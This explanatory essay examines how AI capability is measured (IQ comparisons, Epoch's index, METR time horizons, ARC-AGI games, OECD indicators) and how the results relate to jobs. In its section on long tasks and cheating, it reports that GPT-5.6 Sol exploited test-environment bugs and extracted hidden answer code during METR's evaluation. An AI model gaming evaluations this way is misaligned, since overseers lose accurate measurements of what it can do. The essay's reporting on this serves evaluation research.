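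The factor studies cannot rule out a gap like this because they mostly leave out pictures. None of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests measured spatial ability. Zhu excluded the only benchmark with images from the main analysis because too few models had been tested on it.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. Nobody has a neutral way to list the many possible goals and environments or decide how much each should count, so two people using equally reasonable weights may calculate very different total scores.

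Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Wechsler scores from 2024 were 145 for verbal comprehension and 81 for perceptual reasoning. Its combined score can change greatly depending on how the two are weighted. Counting them equally gives 113. Giving verbal comprehension three quarters of the weight gives 129, which is higher than 97 percent of people would score. Giving perceptual reasoning three quarters gives 97, which is below the human average.

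Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and the unfamiliar pattern in AI "strange intelligence". They conclude that neither a high IQ score nor a bizarre mistake shows whether a machine has broad ability. An image classifier that takes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but people have blind spots too, as optical illusions show.

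Choosing weights is a problem with people too. Psychologists can tolerate this because human abilities correlate, so most sensible weights put people in a similar order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. Among language models on text benchmarks the correlations are strong, which is good evidence that one number can rank those models reasonably well. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is much stronger for comparisons between a model and a person.

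Even that case depends on the gaps lasting. A machine that outperformed nearly everyone at every task would outscore them however the tasks were weighted. Some gaps have already narrowed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, did as well on balancing problems shown in pictures as on those described in words.

### From a score to a job

Davidow and Malone's article was about employment, so its IQ projection matters mainly for what it implies about jobs. IQ predicts how well people do at work. In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51, and many textbooks repeated the figure. Paul Sackett and colleagues revised the estimate to 0.31 in 2022.

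The two estimates differ mainly in a statistical correction. Researchers can measure job performance only among people an employer has hired. If employers prefer high scorers, their staff have a narrower range of scores than the applicants did, which weakens the measured correlation between scores and performance. Earlier researchers raised the figure to compensate, and Sackett and colleagues argued that these corrections were often too large.

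Even a person who scores higher than 90 percent of people on an IQ test will not necessarily do a job better than 90 percent of workers. With a correlation of 0.31 between IQ and job performance, someone at the 90th percentile for IQ, 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, should on average perform 0.4 standard deviations above the mean at work (0.31 × 1.28). That is better than about 65 percent of workers, or 74 percent with the older correlation.

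The link between IQ and job performance is even less certain for a machine. People with higher IQs tend to learn a job faster, but nearly all applicants can also remember what their manager told them the day before, ask a colleague for help and notice that a customer is angry. These basic abilities barely affect the correlation between IQ and performance, because applicants differ little in them. But a machine may lack them, and so do the job much worse than a person with the same score. For example, a model that excels at matrix puzzles is no use as a bookkeeper if it loses track of the accounts halfway through the month.

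The nearest equivalent for machines is Zhu's analysis of four benchmarks that simulate paid work or the use of software tools, including GDPval, a set of professional tasks. Zhu predicted models' scores on each of the four from their average score on the other 11 benchmarks. That average accounted for 77 percent of the variance between models, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.88.

That is far higher than the correlation between IQ and job performance in people, but it relates test scores only to other test scores. The predictors also included the other work-like benchmarks, which probably made the scores easier to predict. Zhu leaves open whether any of these scores predict how well models do real professional work.

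Good performance alone wouldn't determine what happens to employment, which also depends on costs, demand and how employers reorganise work. An August 2026 update to Stanford's "Canaries" study of AI and employment, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found no widespread displacement of workers. But employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The gap is consistent with AI replacing some junior staff, though other changes in hiring could explain part of it.

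Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) reported a smaller effect in Denmark. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and found that chatbots had made no significant difference to earnings or hours in any of 11 occupations. Their data ended in 2024, so they provide little evidence about the effects of newer models.

The Stanford result is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines will replace people as they pass them on the IQ scale, though neither study measured anyone's IQ. If that idea were right, workers with low scores would lose their jobs first. But software development is among the occupations most exposed to AI, and programmers tend to score above average on mental tests.

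## How fast has AI improved on other measures, and was the rate constant?

IQ tests are a poor record of how fast machines have improved, because few testers gave successive systems the same test, and the best models have now reached the top of the Mensa Norway scale. Benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems, are a better record. Most benchmark scores are percentages of correct answers, but Epoch AI combines many of them into an index, and METR converts success rates into lengths of time. Whether progress looks steady depends partly on which of these units a researcher uses.

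### Percentages of correct answers

A percentage score has a true zero, so a system that goes from 20 to 40 percent has doubled its score. But the score can't exceed 100 percent, so it can't keep growing at a constant rate.

On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, the best system scored about 5 percent in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026. The score rose by an average of 6.6 percentage points a month, or 24 percent a month compounded. At either rate, it would pass 100 percent within two weeks. Epoch also corrected the problem set between the two dates, so the scores aren't from exactly the same test.

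Even steady improvement would look uneven in percentages. If the odds of solving a problem had multiplied by about five every three and a half months over those 14 months, the score would have risen from 5 percent to 22, 59, 89 and finally 97.6 percent.

The score also depends on how testers run the model. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns to handle unfamiliar, abstract environments. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9 percent on it when run in specialised software that rival developers cannot use, but 62.7 percent in the benchmark's neutral software.

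When systems approach the maximum score, researchers write a harder test and the percentages drop again. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), published two months after Astra scored 97.6 percent in mathematics, introduced a benchmark that covers eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. The best model scored 12 percent. No model had become worse in those two months, so a forecaster can't measure long-term progress by joining the percentages from successive benchmarks into one series.

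### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by estimating the difficulty of the benchmarks and the capability of the models together. It uses a formula much like Rasch's for mental tests:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

P is the share of a benchmark's marks that a model should get, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch's software looks for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. This allows a model from 2023 to be compared with one from 2026 even if they share no benchmarks, because models released between them were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks.

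Epoch sets the scale's zero and the size of a point by convention, because the data don't determine them. It assigns Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for Astra in September 2026, a gain of about 12 points, or 8.5 percent, a year. If Epoch had subtracted 100 from every score, the two models would score 25.8 and 67, and the growth rate would be 32 percent a year. The yearly gain would still be about 12 points or, without reference to the scale, about three fifths of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

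The rate was not constant. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places a break around April 2024, after which the best score rose about 15 points a year, about 90 percent faster than before. This percentage is valid because it compares gains, which don't depend on where the scale's zero is set. The scores above fit this finding fairly well, with average gains of 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 16 from GPT-5 to Astra.

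A second break may have come in late 2025, at least at Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent eleven weeks inside the company and concluded that AI development there was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because the company's own models were helping. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the estimate at 1.9 times the earlier rate, measured on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

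Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the researchers disclose that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. Their margin is also wide. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts it at about 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

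He also says that publicly released models alone could support the argument that capabilities jumped once, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise improved at the old rate. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out. The difference matters for forecasts because a single jump would bring every predicted date forward by the same amount, while a faster rate would bring later dates forward by more.

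The cause is uncertain too. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending. If they are right, the faster rate would last only as long as spending kept growing.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. It does not measure how long the system can work unattended. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, notes that systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

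METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and computer security to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the successful times. Each AI system then attempts each task several times. In a March 2026 account of its method, METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the system's horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50 percent. The researchers choose the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. They give less weight to tasks that resemble each other, so each task in a family of 16 counts a quarter as much as a task on its own.

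The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. At 80 percent it is h × (1/4)^(1/β). *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's first results for GPT-5, which put the horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 percent success and 25 minutes for 80 percent. These figures imply a β of about 0.8, so each doubling of a task's length divided the odds of success by about 1.8.

A system with a 50 percent success rate can succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

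### Did the horizon double at a constant rate?

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and measured 14 models again. The table shows results for seven models on the new set.

| Model | Released | Horizon at 50 percent | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 |
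| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 |

The horizon barely changed during 2023. It then rose twelvefold in the roughly nine months between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a little over fivefold in the next nine. The margins of error typically run from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate, so the difference between those two periods could be noise. Noise is less likely to explain why growth was so much slower in 2023 than afterward.

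METR summarises the growth as a doubling time, which gets shorter the later the starting date.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Each row includes the models in the rows below it. The first row therefore combines the slow early years with the fast recent ones, and growth before 2023 must have been slower than 3.6-fold a year. METR carried over the old estimates for the three oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, instead of testing them on the new tasks.

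Some of the acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because it changed the test. The new tasks raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55 percent and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent, which made the trend line steeper. Still, the doubling time shortens from row to row on both sets of tasks.

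In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, written in August 2025, Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. This is also an acceleration, but a much milder one than METR's later figure of 89 days since 2024 implies.

All these doubling times predate March 2026, when METR corrected a software mistake that had made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, which is about a third of a doubling. The horizon doubled six times between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, so the correction lengthens the doubling time over that period by at most 5 or 6 percent, too little to cancel the acceleration.

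### Long tasks and cheating

The horizons of the newest models are the least certain, because METR has few tasks long enough to test them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. *how to game the metr plot*, a LessWrong post, points out a similar gap for the leading models of 2025, which had horizons between one and four hours, a range that then contained only 14 tasks.

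After the correction Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. METR tested how far that figure depends on its own choices:

- Leaving out the tasks that are publicly available cuts the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Memorised answers could explain this, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thinks it more likely that they happen to suit this model.
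- Correcting for errors in the human times might cut the horizons of leading models by about 30 percent, though METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60 percent. The longest tasks in a noisy set are probably ones whose length somebody overestimated.
- Crediting the model with success on every task under 15 minutes lowers the horizon from 12 hours to 9.

The last result looks absurd because a better performance gives a worse score. This happens because the model sometimes fails very easy tasks. The formula can fit those failures only by flattening the whole curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50 percent further out.

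In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cheating also made measurement difficult. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

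METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with a margin from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. The lowest and highest figures are over four doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress even at the fastest rate in the table above. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

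In a January 2026 post for METR (2026), one of the time-horizon paper's main authors complained that many people overstate the precision of these measurements. The newest points are likely to be the worst measured, and they have the most influence on estimates of the recent rate.

### Does the rate hold at higher reliability and on real work?

Employers usually need a system to succeed more than half the time. At 80 percent reliability the time horizon is much shorter (25 minutes for GPT-5), and it doesn't always grow at the same rate as the 50 percent horizon. GPT-5's horizon was 49 percent longer than o3's at 50 percent reliability, but only 25 percent longer at 80 percent. Over longer periods, METR finds very similar trends at both levels. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview had reached about four hours at 80 percent by early 2026.

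Naam also gives a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, about five points on Epoch's ECI corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. A straight line on Epoch's chart and an exponential curve on METR's can therefore describe the same progress, so whether AI improves by a fixed amount or a fixed percentage depends on the measure.

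Unlike most paid work, METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check. Naam compared them with internal records from Google and OpenAI. On real work at Google, AI systems reached 80 percent success only on tasks of about nine minutes. At OpenAI the figure was about 16 minutes, after he adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. A benchmark horizon extrapolated from ECI scores would be 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

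The gap is partly due to a difference in units. METR times people who are new to a task, and a specialist who already knows the project might finish it in a tenth of the time. That would account for a factor of ten, but not a factor of 33 or 41.

Naam also argues that real-world progress is much slower than the benchmarks suggest, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. At lower success rates the company's figures look different. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents completed research tasks on their own:

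| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. The horizon at a success rate of about one in four therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. Agents seem to have improved faster at sometimes completing long tasks than at almost always completing short ones. Results also varied by type of work, with agents succeeding on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

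The rate is also lower when models can't reason in writing before they answer. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures such answers across 43 benchmarks. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning.) It gives a horizon of about three minutes for models such as GPT-5.5, with a doubling roughly every year since 2019, about half the pace of METR's full series.

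METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents new results for public models and adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when the researchers asked models to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

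Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, which a computer can check immediately. They can't easily do the same for choosing a research direction, where success may take months to confirm. The steep trends come mostly from tasks like coding and mathematics, and it isn't known how far they apply to tasks like choosing a research direction.

### How long do machines take to cross the human range?

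To outscore 90 percent of people at something, a machine has to cross most of the range of human performance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, has argued that this could happen very quickly. He reasons that by most objective comparisons, such as brain structure or the evolutionary work involved, the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial next to the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. A machine that took a decade to get from mouse to chimpanzee might therefore go from average person to Einstein almost overnight.

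The history of games mostly contradicts him. According to data collected by the researcher Katja Grace and described on Slate Star Codex, chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best, and Go programs took about twenty. In 1997 the best Go program beat an 11-year-old who was playing with an 11-stone handicap. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, but in March 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one, so the last and hardest part of the range took about six months.

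A commenter on the blog suggested a reason for the difference. Early chess programs searched every possible sequence of moves to a certain depth. Each extra move multiplied the number of positions to check, but computing power also multiplied year after year, so search depth grew by a roughly steady amount each year. AlphaGo had learned which moves were worth considering and could skip the rest. If this is right, chess programs improved steadily because programmers kept the same method and ran it on faster chips, while Go programs rose above their earlier trend because the method changed.

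The blogger considered several explanations for why machines take so long to cross the human range. One is that people use very little of their brain's power on unnatural tasks such as chess, so a poor player performs about as badly as anyone could. He doubted this because self-driving cars had also stalled between the worst and the best human drivers, and driving uses abilities that brains evolved to have. Another is that a machine can be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so its average stays in the human range for years. He accepted that this happens but was surprised that it would happen so often.

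Or the human range may really be enormous. He imagined a "Zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the least able people 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. A machine that gained 4 points a year from zero would match a chimpanzee after five years and then need another 45 years to match Einstein.

The nearest real measure is the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times, against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 units, against 2). Yudkowsky and Grace's disagreement about the width of the human range therefore depends partly on the choice of scale, although the number of years a machine took to cross that range does not.

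Even the crossing times come from a skewed sample, because people hold contests between humans and machines only where both have a chance. The sample therefore omits tasks such as long division, where machines passed everyone long ago. Recent crossings have also been much faster than those in chess. On the Mensa Norway puzzles shown as images, the leading models went from below the human average to the top of the test's range in ten months.

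### One rate since 2014?

None of these series covers all eleven years of the 2014 projection. METR's series begins with GPT-2 in 2019, the ECI figures given here begin with GPT-4 in 2023, and FrontierMath Tier 4 has existed only since 2025.

METR's horizon comes closest to growing at a fixed percentage. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Growth then sped up. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of one hour had kept doubling every 196 days, the best model of November 2025 would have had a horizon of 2.6 hours, but METR measured 5.3 hours. The same rate gives 3.4 hours by February 2026, but METR measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

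The time horizon without written reasoning may have grown more steadily, doubling every year since 2019, but it still covers only questions that people answer in a few minutes. No series here supports a single fixed rate of improvement since 2014, in either points or percent.

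## Do machines now outscore most people?

Better benchmark scores show that machines have improved on earlier machines. The 2014 claim compares machines with people, so checking it requires a human baseline, which is the measured score of a stated group of people on the same tasks.

The "human" scores on a results chart can come from very different groups. *VISTA* (2026), a study of AI systems that play visual games, takes its human scores from several sources. For Baby Vision, a set of visual puzzles, they come from 16 adults with university degrees, who got 95 percent of the mazes right. For AI GameStore, a collection of video games, the baseline is the median score of 106 people recruited online. Neither group represents a whole country the way Pearson's norm sample of 2,020 people does.

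### Reading and arithmetic

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has data on much larger groups. Its Survey of Adult Skills tests adults' literacy and numeracy with everyday material, such as notices and price lists. In 2021 the OECD asked computer scientists whether AI could solve the survey's questions. The OECD's 2023 report *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* concludes from their answers that AI could outperform 90 percent of adults in literacy and 57 to 88 percent in numeracy.

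The literacy figure matches the 2014 claim four years before the predicted date. But it comes from experts' opinions about what AI could do, not from a machine's answers, and the adults in the survey were not all American.

The OECD reports that the experts also predicted AI would solve both tests completely by 2026. This is plausible, since a system that can solve research-level mathematics should be able to answer questions about a price list. But some of the survey's questions depend on charts and pictures, which models have often been worse at interpreting.

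In 2025 the OECD published a broader set of AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI on nine scales: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, the highest being full human equivalence. Thirty-two experts wrote the supporting technical report and another 25 reviewed it. The indicators rated the AI of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale.

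These levels are only a ranking, so level 3 does not mean 60 percent of human ability, and no level corresponds to a percentile. The OECD wanted scales that non-specialists could understand, because even AI researchers find it unclear how benchmark results relate to real tasks. It concedes that the higher levels often lack good benchmarks, so those ratings will depend on judgement for some time.

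The OECD later compared the ratings with what different occupations require. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, a small gap between the two means an occupation is more exposed to AI, but the OECD does not treat the gap as a prediction of job losses.

### A percentile of which people?

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that does use percentiles. It measures progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.

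| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Levels of AGI" rated narrow systems separately from general ones. A chess program could be superhuman at chess, while the chatbots of 2023 were only "emerging" as general systems. To reach a given level as a general system, an AI has to perform at that level on most of a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills.

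The 2014 target of 90 percent resembles the "expert" level but uses a different comparison group. Morris and colleagues compare a machine only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its English writing against fluent, literate English speakers. Suppose one American in ten can read Spanish. A program as good as the median Spanish reader would be "competent" on their scale, but it would read Spanish better than 95 percent of Americans. It is easy to beat most of the population at any uncommon skill because most people never learned it.

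### Ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares machines with a well-educated adult. Its method comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of test results. The theory arranges human mental abilities in three levels, with the general factor, *g*, at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those.

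Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each 10 percent of the total score. They divided each ability into tasks adapted from human tests. Working memory, for example, has 2 percent for text, 2 for sound, 4 for images and 2 for combining them. An assessor gives the tasks to a system and scores the results by hand. A total of 100 percent counts as AGI.

| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
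|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5's score of 57 percent is its share of the available marks, not the percentage of people it outperforms. Most people would presumably also score below 100 percent, because full marks require mastery of all ten abilities, and a college degree doesn't guarantee that.

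GPT-5's scores on individual abilities are more informative than its total. It got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, where it would surely beat the median adult. But it scored zero on storing new memories, which includes tasks such as recalling a grocery list or the name of someone met yesterday. Almost any adult can do these things, so GPT-5 was far below the median person on this ability.

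The total also depends on the weights. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) imagines a system that scores 90 percent on speed and nothing on memory storage. It would still earn 9 points for speed, though he doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent. If memory storage counted for 30 percent and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 percent to 44 percent.

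*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises ordinary averaging because it lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, penalises weakness too heavily, because a single zero makes the total zero. GPT-5 would then score no higher than a pocket calculator, which is hard to accept. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that the total can mislead, and recommend reporting the whole profile.

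The fixed list of abilities has the advantage that a developer can't pass by excelling at only a favourable subset, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out. But the same paper finds the definition unclear on whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when somebody prompts it.

Hendrycks and colleagues scored no model newer than GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Their table is therefore good evidence about whether the claim came true by its deadline, but weaker evidence about the systems of late 2026.

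Hendrycks and colleagues also describe "capability contortions", in which developers use a model's strength to cover for a weakness. If a model can't store memories, for example, developers can give it a very long text each time containing everything it should remember. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as an inefficient substitute that won't work for tasks lasting weeks. How much credit such substitutes deserve became a practical question in 2026, when one model got two very different scores on the same set of games.

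### Puzzles for untrained people

The ARC Prize Foundation runs contests based on puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet began designing in 2019. The puzzles require only basic ideas, such as objects and symmetry, so education should give people little advantage. In ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

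The human data came from 13,405 attempts by 407 volunteers, according to *Think Fast* (2026), the same study that measured time horizons without written reasoning. A task took about five minutes on average. Each task was solved by at least two people, but the average volunteer scored about 60 percent.

Machines can now outscore most people on the ARC Prize puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning program in that year's contest scored 91.25 percent, up from 24.03 percent for the previous year's winner. Entrants built these programs for the contest, so the scores don't show that the programs reason well elsewhere.

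General-purpose models may have had special preparation too. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a version of Google's Gemini 3 that referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while solving a task. Those are the right number codes for ARC's colours, but the instructions had mentioned neither the codes nor the name of the test. The Foundation concludes that the model's training data contained plenty of ARC material.

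ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few controls. To win, the player must work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The Foundation tested 486 members of the public, not selected for any special skill, at a centre in San Francisco. They received at least $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed, and they typically tried about nine games. Researchers excluded a few people who rushed through the games with little effort, which probably raised measured human performance slightly.

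### What "humans solve 100 percent" means

ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100 percent of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level, so the figure doesn't show that an ordinary person would finish all of them. The testers tried 414 candidate games, and the final collection has 135.

The 100 percent figure therefore comes from how the games were selected. No one had to solve every game, and a game could be included even if eight out of ten people failed it, although six or more people solved many of the games.

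The scoring is also unusual. It compares the number of actions a machine takes on each level with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / machine actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and a machine takes 100, it scores 1 percent for the level. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for beating the baseline. A machine could score 62.7 percent by completing every level with 26 percent more actions than the baseline, or by playing efficiently but failing some levels, so the score isn't the percentage of games solved.

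The human baseline changed after launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the launch version, which used the second-best of the ten players. By April the Foundation had switched to the median player among those who completed the level, taking the less efficient of the two middle players when the number was even. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25 percent at launch and 0.50 percent in the April version of the paper.

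Even the easier baseline is above the median person, because it leaves out the testers who failed. If only four of the ten testers complete a level, the baseline is the third-best result of all ten. A machine that takes fewer actions than that has beaten more than half the testers on that level.

### One model, two scores

A harness is the software around a model. It passes the model its input, carries out the model's commands, and determines which tools the model can use and how much it remembers from one step to the next. The same model can perform very differently in two harnesses.

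GPT-6 Astra's two scores from September 2026, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, came from different harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls them the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, and they differ mainly in memory. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which condenses older parts of a long conversation.

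Memory raised Astra's score more than extra reasoning did. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent at the lowest reasoning setting, "none". With the Standard harness, it scored 34 points lower at the highest setting. The adapter's best run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the Standard harness.

OpenAI had already complained about the test conditions in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported large gains for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same two features. Later models show similar gaps, in figures that Faisal reported in December:

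| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because they all play under the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news coverage for comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, because only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison uses Astra's Standard score of 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's.

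But the adapter seems fairer for comparing machines with people. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, which wouldn't normally count as outside help. ARC Prize partly disagrees because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes.

Some harnesses clearly give too much help. Researchers at Duke University built one while looking at three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without it. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet objects to software that contains knowledge about the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided testers report the settings and the cost.

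With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. It therefore outperformed most of the testers at learning these games. It cost about $340 a game, while a human tester cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses. It is unclear whether 62.7 percent on the Standard harness also beats the typical tester, because that person would have failed some games too.

ARC Prize says it is not claiming Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems people deal with at work.

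### Work on a computer

The tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) are closer to office work. The benchmark consists of 108 professional workflows on a desktop computer, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. The workflows run across several applications, including specialised software, and require the agent to use the screen as a person would. METR's time horizons, by contrast, come mostly from programming tasks that a model can complete by typing commands.

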